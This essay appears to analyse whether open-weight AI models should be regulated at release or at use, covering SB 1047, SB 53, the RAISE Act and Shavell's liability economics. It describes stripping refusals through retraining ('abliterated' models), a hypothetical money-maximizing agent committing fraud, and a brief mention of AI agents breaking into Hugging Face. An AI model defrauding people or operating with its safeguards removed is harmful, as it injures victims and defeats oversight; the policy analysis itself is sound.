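# Regulating the use of open-weight AI models rather than their development

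## What the terms mean, and when punishment after the harm works

Governments can regulate AI by putting duties on the companies that train models, or they can leave those companies alone and punish the people who use the models to do harm. Opponents of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models, argued for punishing harmful use, as have opponents of later bills. Their view has considerable merit, because the same model can draft a tax return and a phishing email, and phishing is already a crime. But a law against harmful use protects people only if someone can find the offender or if the prospect of punishment deters them. That condition is hardest to meet with open-weight models, because anyone can download them, alter them and run them where nobody is watching.

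### One example for all the terms

An AI model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that together store what the model has learned. A company can keep the model closed, holding the weights on its own machines and letting customers send requests, or it can publish the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, define an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download. People often call such models "open source", but the term is loose because most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Without these, someone who downloads the model can run and alter it but can't rebuild it from scratch.

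Suppose a company trains a model and puts the weights on the internet. The company is the developer, and publishing the weights is the release. Later, a person downloads the weights to a home computer, which changes nothing outside that computer. The person then builds an agent by connecting the model to software that lets it browse the web, send email, open accounts and move money, with little or no human approval of each step. The person tells the agent to earn as much money as it can, switches it on and leaves it running. This is deployment, because the system's outputs have begun to affect other people, and the person is the system's operator.

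The developer of a closed model is involved in every deployment, because each request passes through machines the developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model may not know that the operator exists. Someone between the two may also retrain the downloaded model and republish it, which makes them the developer of the new version. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often go through many such stages, in several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to say who should be held responsible for a harm. The distinction between release and deployment also matters politically, because anyone who wants to regulate only deployment has to say whether publishing a model counts as deploying it.

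### Why the goal matters

A maximizing agent is one whose instruction sets no point at which it has finished, such as "Earn as much money as you can." If it earns $500 on the first night, it can still earn more the next. Any step that brings in money counts as progress, whether it is honest freelance work, an invented customer review or a false invoice, unless the operator's instructions or the model's training rule it out.

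Compare an instruction to earn $500 by Friday, spend no more than $50, write to nobody who has not written first, and then stop. This is a bounded agent. The bounds do not make it honest, and it might defraud somebody of exactly $500. They do limit how long it runs and how many people it touches, so the operator can say roughly what the worst outcome would look like before switching it on. The operator of the maximizing agent cannot. (Agents do not always follow instructions so literally. One told to earn without limit may stall, or refuse, or simply do badly at it. The trouble is that nothing in the goal itself supplies a reason to stop.)

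The law is harder to apply here because the harm can grow far beyond anything the operator gains or owns, and because the operator may never have meant anyone to lose money. Fraud normally requires intent, and a prosecutor may find that the defendant intended only to make money.

### What publication changes

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI products that show most of the difference between closed and open-weight models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI has also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If evaluators had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it and released a better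 version, but it could not have changed the copies already on other people's machines. Tse and colleagues say that a correction to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

The provider of a closed model can also check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. After an open release, Tse and colleagues write, developers can neither monitor deployments nor trace a given misuse back to its source. In the running example, this means the developer cannot see the agent at work, though it would otherwise have been best placed to do so.

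Developers build in two kinds of safeguards, and users can get around both. Some are separate programs that screen requests and answers, which a person running the model at home can leave out. Developers also train the model itself to refuse some requests, but further training can undo this. Casper and colleagues think that enough of it will defeat any model's safeguards, so a developer can only make the job tedious. The operator may not have to do that job, because someone else has usually done it already. *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from CBS News, reports that a search for "abliterated", the term for a model stripped of its refusals, finds more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Peter Garraghan, who founded a company that sells protection for AI systems, told CBS News that every open-weight model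 has an abliterated version. He may be overstating this, but the count suggests that stripped models are easy to find.

A more durable measure is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report successes with knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and one failure, when researchers tried a version of the method on gpt-oss. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Filtering looks even less promising for an agent that makes money, since the skill it needs to write a persuasive sales email also lets it write a fraudulent one.

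Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise to run or retrain, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced people. An operator who has to rent that computing power probably leaves a customer record with the provider. Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction, out of their list of risks, because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Z.AI, which wrote the framework jointly with the safety organisation Concordia AI, publishes open models and has an interest in that finding. The finding also concerns how likely an agent is to go wrong, not whether anyone could find its operator afterwards. Tse and colleagues agree that open release makes the operator harder to find.

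Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that put the best open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. More recently, according to CBS News, the Chinese developer Moonshot said that its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the top models of Anthropic and OpenAI but outperforms some leading closed models in certain categories.

The case for leaving release alone is that a rule that stops a release prevents beneficial uses of the model as well as fraud. Researchers can examine an open-weight model directly, hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and people can adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect. When Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents, it turned to open-weight models because the safeguards on closed ones wrongly flagged its investigation as an attack and blocked it.

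### Use or development, before or after

The slogan "regulate use, not development" conflates two distinctions. The first is whether the law regulates the person who uses a model or the company that trains and releases it. The second is whether the law applies before an activity starts or after harm has happened. A law can regulate either party at either stage.

| | Before the harm | After the harm |
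|---|---|---|
| **Use** | A duty to register an agent before switching it on | A prosecution of the operator for fraud |
| **Development** | A test that a model must pass before release | Liability of the developer for harm that others do with the model |

People who say that the law should punish harmful use are asking for prosecution after the harm. Their arguments often count against only one of the alternatives. If nobody yet knows how to test a model for danger, that is an argument against requiring a test before release, but not against developer liability. If a developer cannot foresee what strangers will do with its model, that is an argument against liability, but there may still be a case for the test. If nobody can find the operator, that weakens the case for prosecution as well as for a duty to register.

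A duty to register AI agents would be hard to enforce. Steven Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguishes three stages at which the law can step in. It can prevent an act, punish the act whether or not harm follows, or wait for the harm. A hotel that operates without legally required sprinklers, for example, is fined even if there is never a fire. Registration would mostly work in this second way. Officials can't be there to stop an operator from starting an unregistered agent, so they would have to punish the operator for running it, and somebody would first have to notice it. That is hard when the agent is a program on a home computer and hasn't harmed anyone yet. A test before release is easier to enforce, at least against domestic developers, because a company that publishes a large model does so in public and usually under its own name.

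### Shavell's four factors

Economists have a standard way of judging when punishment after the harm is enough. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) compares liability, under which people pay for the harm they cause, with regulation, under which an authority sets safety rules in advance. The choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the person who does harm can pay for it, whether that person might avoid being sued, and what each method costs to administer. Shavell thought existing law broadly fits these factors, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment directly.

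The case for punishing use is strongest when officials know less about an activity than the people engaged in it. Waiting then makes sense, because harm is itself evidence of danger. In the 2003 chapter, Shavell gives an example that opponents of SB 1047 could use. If the state cannot tell who will draw a gun and threaten somebody, it may do best to let people carry guns and punish those who brandish them. Officials likewise cannot tell which downloads of a model will end in fraud. But this reasoning assumes that the person acting knows more than officials do, and the operator of a maximizing agent may not. The operator knows the instruction but has little idea how the agent will carry it out, while the developer has tested the model but knows nothing about this use of it. Shavell's opposite example is an insecticide that officials know causes cancer but whose users do not. Threats of punishment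 do little to deter people who cannot see the danger, so the state may do better to prevent the use or simply warn them. How closely agents resemble the insecticide depends on how much testing can reveal before release.

Limited ability to pay, by contrast, weakens the case for punishment after the harm. A cinema fire can do far more damage than the owner can pay for, and once a claim exceeds everything the owner has, making it larger adds no deterrence. Lawyers call a person in this position judgment-proof. An AI agent that can write to thousands of strangers overnight can put a person of ordinary means in the same position.

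Punishment after the harm also works less well when the wrongdoer is likely to escape. The victim of a car accident usually knows who the other driver was, so the state can leave it to victims to sue. When the driver flees, the law may treat the same collision as a crime and send the police to look for him. Harm done by an AI agent on a private machine resembles a hit-and-run, because the victims see only an email address or a shop front, not the person running the agent. Where wrongdoers are very hard to catch, Shavell favours prevention. If people who pollute a reservoir are seldom caught, the answer may be to put a fence around it. The nearest thing to a fence for AI is to keep the weights unpublished, which also shuts out every honest user. The developer has to make this choice before release, since weights that have been withheld can still be published later but published weights can't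 be recalled.

Administrative cost, however, favours liability, because most dangerous acts cause no harm and a system that waits for harm has far fewer cases to handle. Shavell supposes that if accident law tried to police all dangerous conduct, its caseload would be at least a thousand times larger. Most agents instructed to make money will presumably hurt no one, but a register would have to cover all of them. Regulators keep costs down by choosing things that are easy to inspect and judge. For example, they require sprinklers in a hotel but do not usually check how much wood is in the basement. The release of a large model seems easier to inspect and judge than the nightly conduct of a private agent.

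Some of this can be put in algebra, as Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, does. A person spends an amount *x* on care. An accident happens with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as care rises, and does harm *h*. Society does best when the person picks the *x* that makes

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *h*

as small as possible. A person who faces only liability looks at something else. If *q* is the probability of suit after an accident and *y* is everything the person owns, the sum to be kept small is

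*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*),

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. When suit is certain and the assets cover the harm, the two sums are the same and liability alone produces the right amount of care. In every other case the person behaves as though the harm were smaller than it is.

Regulation has a different fault in the model. The regulator cannot tell one person's risk from another's and has to set a single standard, so people who pose little danger spend too much on care and those who pose great danger spend too little. Which fault is worse depends on *q* and *y*. If they are somewhat low, Shavell finds that liability and regulation work best together, with a more lenient standard than regulation alone would need. If either is low enough, regulation alone is best.

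The model behind that last result assumes that nobody can begin the activity without meeting the regulator's standard. An anonymous operator with modest savings otherwise seems to fit the result, but anyone with downloaded weights can begin whenever they like. Such a person can ignore a duty to register as easily as they can ignore fraud law, with about the same chance of getting away with it. The result therefore supports regulating those who cannot evade the rule. Developers are the obvious candidates, provided that the law can reach them.

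### The arithmetic of deterrence

For someone deciding whether to switch on an agent, the matter comes down to one condition. Punishment deters a person who weighs gains against losses only if

probability of capture × penalty > gain.

The following figures for the operator in the running example are invented. The agent's frauds bring in $10,000 and cost the victims $1 million in total. The authorities catch 2% of such operators. This operator's assets total $50,000, including the $10,000 from the frauds.

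The court can collect at most $50,000 of the $1 million fine, so with a 2% chance of being caught, the operator's expected penalty is $1,000, a tenth of the $10,000 gain. If the court could collect the whole fine, the expected penalty would be $20,000, and an operator who did the sum would leave the agent off. To deter at these odds, the penalty would have to exceed $500,000, which is ten times what the court can collect. Raising the fine to $10 million would therefore make no difference to the operator. Better detection would, but the authorities would have to catch more than one operator in five, over ten times as many as they do now.

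This calculation overstates how well the law deters, because it assumes the harm is certain. Suppose that only one such agent in ten defrauds anyone and that the operator makes $10,000 either way. The operator's chance of facing a penalty then drops to 0.2%, and the penalty would have to exceed $5 million to deter them.

Punishing the act instead of the harm can reduce the penalty needed for deterrence to an amount people can pay. In an example of Shavell's, an act earns a person 50 and has a 10% chance of doing harm of 1,000. A penalty that waits for the harm deters only people who own at least 500, because 10% of 500 is 50. A certain penalty of 100 for the act itself deters anyone who owns at least 50. A fine for running an unregistered agent would work the same way, but it depends on the penalty being certain. If the chance of capture is only 2%, a fine for the act has the same problem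 as damages for the harm, because people may not own enough to be deterred.

The law usually uses prison to punish people with little money, and the threat of prison does not depend on how much the operator owns. Shavell argues that the state should use it only after exhausting fines, because it is costly to society. In the invented case, a sentence would have to seem as bad to the operator as losing $500,000. A few years in prison might well seem that bad to many people, so criminal law is better suited to this case than a claim for damages. The state would still have to catch the operator and, for fraud, prove intent. An operator who honestly expects the agent to stay within the law will also not take the threat of prison, or any other penalty, into account.

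Applied to a real case, the factors and the arithmetic turn into five questions.

1. Does anyone notice the harm? A firm notices an empty account. Ten thousand people who each lost $3 to a false shop may never complain, and none of them sees the whole.
2. Can anyone trace it to a person? Investigators have to get from the harm to a machine or an account, and from there to a human being. The trail can end at either stage.
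3. Is that person within reach? A name is of little use if its owner lives where no court or police force will act. These first steps multiply. If victims notice half of all such harms, investigators trace a tenth of those, and two in five of the people they identify are within reach, the chance of capture is 2%.
4. Can a penalty bite? The person needs something to lose, whether money or liberty, and must have seen the danger early enough for the threat to matter.
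5. Can anyone repair the harm? A bank can refund a stolen payment, sometimes out of its own pocket. Where the harm is a death, a conviction may deter the next operator but does nothing for the victim, and the case for stepping in beforehand is correspondingly stronger.

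## California's SB 1047 and the case for regulating deployment

California's legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have put its main duties on developers, who are far easier to find than the anonymous operator of an AI agent. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the research company Answer.AI, argued for regulating deployment instead, in enough detail that his argument can be tested.

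### What the final bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. A staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), put this at roughly ten times the computing power behind any model then in existence. Someone who retrained a covered model became its new developer only if the retraining took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Below that line, the original developer was meant to stay responsible for what others made of its model. (The drafting is poor. Read literally, the definition takes in a retrained copy only where the retraining cost more than $10 million, which leaves out the cheap alterations that caused most of the argument. The developer's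 safety plan had to deal with those alterations in any case.)

The duties all concerned "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little human supervision. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted. Where a model had acted with little supervision, its conduct had to be such that a human who did the same would have committed a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The operator of a maximizing agent can be difficult to prosecute because they may never have intended a fraud. The bill's wording avoids this difficulty because a court would look at what the agent did, not at what the operator intended. But the agent in the running example cost its victims $1 million. It would take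 500 such agents to reach the $500 million threshold, and the bill leaves unclear whether the damage done by separate operators would be added together.

SB 1047 would have required a developer to secure its model against theft and misuse and write a safety plan before training began. The plan had to include tests for critical harm and explain how those tests accounted for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. Before release, the developer had to run the tests, keep the results and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

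The bill also partly addressed attribution. It required developers to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, back to that model. Knowing which model an agent ran on would help in a suit against the developer, but police looking for the operator would still have to consider everyone who had downloaded that model. The bill also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to record the identity, payment details and internet addresses of customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. Running a single agent takes far less computing power, so its operator would not have appeared in those records.

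The bill's shutdown requirement was narrower than commonly believed. A developer had to be able to stop training a model and shut down the copies it controlled, but not copies on other people's machines.

Only the state's Attorney General could sue under the bill. A court could fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, and courts could look past a corporate structure that a company had set up to escape liability. The bill combined conditions before release with liability afterwards, and would have left existing law on fraud and other misuse unchanged.

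### What changed after the protests

Earlier versions were harder on developers of open-weight models.

| | Earlier version | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million |
| Copies subject to shutdown | Those in the possession of any "person" | Those the developer controls |
| Retraining that creates a new developer | More than 25% of the original computing power | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million |
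| Standard for the developer | Reasonable assurance against critical harm | Reasonable care |
| Fines | For violations generally | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, had promised changes on shutdown and retraining to meet the concerns of open-source developers, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The cost threshold was mainly meant to reassure start-ups. The later changes came in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, who was counsel at one of the bill's sponsors, presents the $10 million floor as a permanent protection for the open-source ecosystem that no agency could remove. Another August amendment limited the developer's responsibility to harm that its model caused or "materially enabled", so the developer would not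 be responsible for damage that a criminal could have done just as easily without the model.

The amendments resolved the objection to a "kill switch" but not the one about liability. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted in the committee's analysis, wanted liability to fall on "the user who intended to do harm" because a developer could not foresee every use. In August, the House Science Committee Democrats warned Wiener that large companies would publish fewer models if the original developer were held responsible for other people's misuse.

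In July, Wiener (2024) replied to two investment firms that opposed the bill. His letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, said that nobody would need a licence to train or release a model. It said that developers of the largest models would have to test them before release and take basic precautions, which the big laboratories had already promised to do. He added that people harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law. This is a fair answer to anyone who thought that developers currently face no liability. But it leaves open what an open-weight developer should do when a model fails the test, a problem Howard had raised in June.

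### Howard's argument

Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, distinguishes releasing a model from deploying it. Weights do nothing by themselves, and running the model only turns one list of numbers into another. He argues that harm can occur only once someone connects the output to the world, for example by letting it send emails or decide who receives a benefit. He also counts connecting a model to outside systems during training as deployment, and would regulate this even within the company.

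Model weights are harmless until someone uses them, but that doesn't settle whom to regulate. The insecticide in Shavell's example is also harmless in its tin, and the state may still do better to act before the customer opens it. Whether regulators should wait until a model is used depends on whom they can reach at each stage, and publishing the weights is often the last step taken by a publicly known party.

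Howard then argues that retraining can change a model's behaviour quickly and cheaply. His example is Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese open-weight model. Asked about the detention camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang, it called reports of them "a complete lie", in line with the Chinese government's position. Other developers retrained it for about 0.03% of the original training time to make Dolphin, which answered that China had detained an estimated one million people or more. The rule then under discussion would have left Qwen's developer responsible for Dolphin, because the retraining was well below the 25% needed to shift responsibility.

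The Assembly committee's staff, who supported the bill, had the same worry. Under the revised threshold, the original developer still had to guarantee a model against retraining that used nearly a third of the original computing power, and the staff wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible". Using a leaked and possibly unreliable figure, they put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, which is about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of that training data.

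Howard concludes from this that no developer can show a model is safe before releasing it. Whatever its author intended, a law that requires such proof would therefore ban the release of every model above the threshold and leave only closed models at the frontier.

Howard's conclusion is too broad, even for the version of the bill he read. That version required developers to show only that a model posed no unreasonable risk of a few extreme harms, not that it was safe for every purpose. The Dolphin example shows that retraining can easily change which requests a model will answer, but not that a few hours of retraining can teach a model to design a weapon. Howard says that more than 99% of the computing time normally goes into the base model, before any such adjustment. A developer could therefore remove the refusals itself and test what the model can then do. If the modified model is little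 help to someone planning mass murder, the developer has a decent case for releasing it, and the August change to "reasonable care" would have made that case easier to make.

Howard is right, however, about a model that would be a real help. No safeguard would reliably survive publication of the weights, so a developer who took the bill seriously could not have published them. Wiener called it false that the bill would effectively ban open releases. The bill would not have banned all of them, but it probably would have banned the open release of any model with such a capability, and supporters should have been more willing to defend that.

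Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, came closer to doing so. Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article that Wiener's office helped to place, accepts that compliance would be demanding for open models much more advanced than those of the time. He points to an open model that people were using to make child abuse images against its developer's terms, and writes that "now the model is released and we can never go back". He therefore wants a democratic process, rather than the least cautious company, to decide about the risk before a model is released.

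Howard and Bengio thus rely on the same fact. If retraining were difficult, a developer could build in safeguards and publish the model with some confidence, and they would have much less to disagree about. Because it is easy, Howard thinks a test before release asks for the impossible, while Bengio thinks release is the last point at which anyone can prevent the harm. The ease of retraining cannot decide between them. That depends on how bad the worst uses are, how much good an open release does and whether the law can deal with misuse afterwards. (It also depends on whether a comparable foreign model would be available anyway, as Howard believed.)

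### What Howard concedes

Howard proposes replacing "model" with "system" in the bill. The law would then cover any deployed system built on models whose combined computing power exceeded the threshold. Whoever deployed such a system would test it as a whole, provide human oversight and, where useful, screen its inputs and outputs. Howard thinks this is easier to legislate because theft, illegal discrimination and making drugs are already crimes, whatever tools the criminal uses.

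He then admits that another developer could always remove the safeguards, since regulation of this kind "can't actually control what people do" and can only determine which conduct is legal. Two days later, Howard (2024) went further in *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047*, writing that covering systems instead of models "would not stop a bad actor" from deliberately doing harm and would only keep well-meaning people from doing harm by accident.

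Howard therefore has to give up the claim, made in the first essay, that the law can exempt release without any loss of safety. The choice is then between keeping the most powerful models in a few companies' hands and letting everyone, good or bad, use them fully. Howard describes this choice in the second essay and calls it a question of values that no politician had yet faced. That position is more defensible, but it is a judgment about values and no longer a technical correction to a badly worded bill.

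Regulating deployment could still do some good. If the operator in the running example is honest but hasn't thought about what the agent might do, a rule requiring them to test the agent on invented customers first and personally approve every invoice could prevent the fraud altogether. But the operator would have to know about the rule and choose to follow it, and under Howard's amendment it would not apply to an agent running on a model below the threshold. An operator who ignored the rule would face one more charge if caught, but the chance of catching them would remain 2%, or whatever it was before.

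### Blenders and motors

Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reached a similar conclusion by comparing AI models to electric motors. *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024) classes both as technologies, which become applications only when someone builds them into a product. The same motor technology can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. If the law held motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful, and the public would lose blenders and dialysis machines. Ng would therefore regulate applications and, if necessary, ban some of them.

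Ng's motor analogy is a good argument against unlimited liability. A manufacturer that had to pay for every bomb built with its motors would be in an impossible position, and so would a developer that had to pay for every phishing email written with its model. SB 1047 was narrower, because it required both extreme harm and a failure by the developer to meet its own duties. Ng wrote before the August amendments, but the bill already had a $500 million damage threshold, which he mentions.

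His own example also counts against him. If manufacturers could avoid liability by making tiny motors, then a motor's power limits the damage its application can do. A very small motor will not drive a car, even though the motor alone doesn't show whether a blender is safe. SB 1047's threshold rested on the same idea. Computing power is a crude measure of what a model can do, but Wiener defended it as a way to exempt models already known to lack dangerous capabilities.

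The comparison is weakest on who makes the application. A company makes blenders in a factory and sells them under its own name, so an inspector can visit it and a customer can sue it. The motor is a minor part of a guided bomb, whose maker also needs explosives, a guidance system and the skill to assemble them. With an agent, the model supplies most of the skill, and the operator may need only some freely available software and a sentence of instructions. Nobody sells the finished agent or puts a name on it, so a regulator of applications would have no manufacturer to visit and would not know about the private person running it.

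Ng acknowledges that there is "no known defense" against retraining that removes an open model's safety training, and adds that people also get around the safeguards on closed models. That is fair, though developers of closed models can at least close the accounts involved. In a second letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), he objects to vague duties, such as protecting a model against "misuse" when experts disagree about how to do it, and fears that a jury might later judge a developer's precautions with hindsight. These objections are separate from his analogy and stronger than it. He proposes a ban on sexual deepfakes made without consent, standard watermarks for generated content and more safety research. None of these would do much to stop or identify a private operator whose agent sends false invoices.

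### What the veto said about use

Newsom's veto could be read as a victory for use-based regulation. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Howard had proposed a similar focus on use to the bill's authors in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*. Its section "Focus on Usage, Not Development" suggested rules for AI in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

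Such rules suit a hospital, which has an address, a licence and records to inspect, but not an agent running on a home computer. A home is not a high-risk setting under this test, and writing a persuasive email is one of the most basic things a language model does.

Newsom wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could create "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. A regulator who took this objection seriously would examine more models before release, including some small enough for people to run at home, rather than leave development alone. The objection also counts against Howard's amendment, which kept the threshold and applied it to systems.

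Newsom also wanted to prevent harm rather than rely on punishing it afterward. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails", and "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors. He did not explain how to enforce those consequences against someone nobody can identify. His veto message never mentions open-weight models, so it does not support exempting their release. He wanted regulators to pay more attention to where people use AI and to have better evidence, and both are compatible with duties on developers.

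### The laws that followed

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed *SB 53* (2025), also by Wiener. Like SB 1047, it regulates developers and uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it mostly requires disclosure. Developers must publish how they manage the gravest risks and report serious incidents, but they are not banned from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, as they would have been under SB 1047. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the final law also left out the "kill switch" and outside audits in earlier proposals. At one stage legislators added a $100 million revenue test to the definition of a large developer to spare start-ups.

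SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists crime or a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human intervention among the dangers, but these count only if they could do harm on that scale. The agent in the running example acts with little human intervention, but its $1 million of damage is a thousandth of the threshold. Even if an agent could do enough damage, the law's duties would fall on the developer, and ordinary criminal law would apply to the operator.

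SB 53 is less definite than SB 1047 about altered copies. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count of 10²⁶ operations includes later retraining and other material changes as well as the original training. This stops a developer from staying under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. It is less clear whether someone who adds a little training to a large published model has also trained a frontier model. SB 1047 answered that question with its $10 million floor. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the incidents that developers must report, including unauthorised access or changes to a model's weights that lead to death or injury. This would cover the theft of a closed model. With an open-weight model, the public already has access and the licence usually permits changes,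 so a copy stripped of its refusals would seldom qualify. The developer would have something to report only if the copy then contributed to a catastrophe or someone lost control of it, and only if the developer heard about it.

New York's RAISE Act also regulates developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the state's Department of Financial Services as regulator, and requires large developers to publish safety protocols. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An agent running in a Brooklyn flat could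 bring its model within the Act, but the duties would still belong to whoever trained the model. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, written before the amendments, notes that the Act does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class.

New York did address altered copies directly. Hochul wrote in her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), that when an unaffiliated third party has modified a model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. This allowance is sensible because the developer of an open-weight model may learn of an incident from the news. If the incident involved an agent on a private machine, the developer could confirm which model the agent used and perhaps how someone had altered it, but probably not who operated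 it.

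## The campaign in Washington to punish harmful use

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was one of the two investment firms that Wiener answered in his letter about SB 1047. In January 2025, as a new Congress and administration took office, it made its case to lawmakers across the country. The firm invests in AI companies, so it stands to gain if the law spares them. It replies that its funds last 10 to 20 years and that it would lose money if the AI market collapsed after a public backlash. But its interest in public trust doesn't give it a reason to want its own companies to pay when a stranger misuses their products.

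### Hammers and email

In the firm's essay, *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Matt Perault (2025) bases his argument on comparisons with hammers and internet protocols. He points out that the law punishes a person who attacks somebody with a hammer, yet legislators have no separate code for making hammers. They also left alone the protocols that carry web pages and email. People could build what they liked on top of these, and anyone who used the result to break the law was held responsible.

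The hammer comparison fits a person who asks a model for a phishing email and then sends it. It fits an agent less well, because a hammer does not choose its target and its user is usually near the victim. Email is a closer comparison, but it only partly supports Perault's argument. The original email protocol did not check that a message came from the address it gave, so forged messages were easy to send and their senders were hard to trace. Leaving the protocol alone was probably still right, given how much people built on it. But its design affected how well anyone could later enforce the law against misuse, and a decision to publish a model's weights also affects enforcement.

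Perault also argues that existing law covers the crimes people fear. Fraud, civil rights, antitrust and consumer protection law make no exception for AI, so rules on how engineers train a model don't change whether a criminal who uses it is liable. This is correct, and a strong point for ordinary crimes. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 would help the victims in the running example, but Perault's proposals for technical training for prosecutors and better information sharing between agencies might. However, he doesn't discuss what investigators should do when nobody knows who the criminal is.

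Finally, he argues that rules on development favour companies that are already big, because a large company can assign dozens of lawyers to complicated rules and a start-up cannot. This would be a serious objection to rules that covered every developer, but it has less force against SB 1047, which applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

### The programme for Congress

a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* turned the slogan into nine proposals, of which the first is "Punish harmful uses of AI". The firm wants Congress to state explicitly that criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law apply in cases involving AI. It also wants the Justice Department and other agencies to look for gaps in those laws, and Congress to give them the budget, staff and expertise to bring cases. Congress would take the lead on model development. States would punish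 harmful uses within their borders, and their courts would go on hearing claims for damages.

Other parts of the roadmap do concern development. As one option, the firm suggests that a federal office test what AI can do in areas such as weapons of mass destruction and evading human control. It presents the tests as a way to gather evidence and does not propose requiring models to pass them before release. Developers of the more powerful models would also publish a short label with the maker's name, the release date, the intended uses, the languages and the licence. The label might help a customer choose a model, but an investigator could not use it to find out who was running a particular copy.

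a16z would also let AI companies share information about criminal misuse without breaching antitrust law. This could work well for closed models, whose providers see customers' requests, but the developer of an open-weight model would have little to share. a16z accepts that AI will let people with minimal technical skill carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, but it concludes that AI creates no additional risk overall because it strengthens defenders as well. That may be true for a bank with a security department, but it is much less likely for a pensioner who receives a false invoice. Having more capable attackers also means that investigators have more people to consider.

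### Who would pay

*A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, published by a16z, deals with compensation. Its central proposal is a rebuttable presumption that users are liable for "prompted outputs". A court would assume that the user who prompted the model was responsible unless an injured person seeking damages from the developer showed otherwise. In a16z's example, the injured person could do this by showing that the developer intentionally designed the product to do wrong, whatever the user did or intended.

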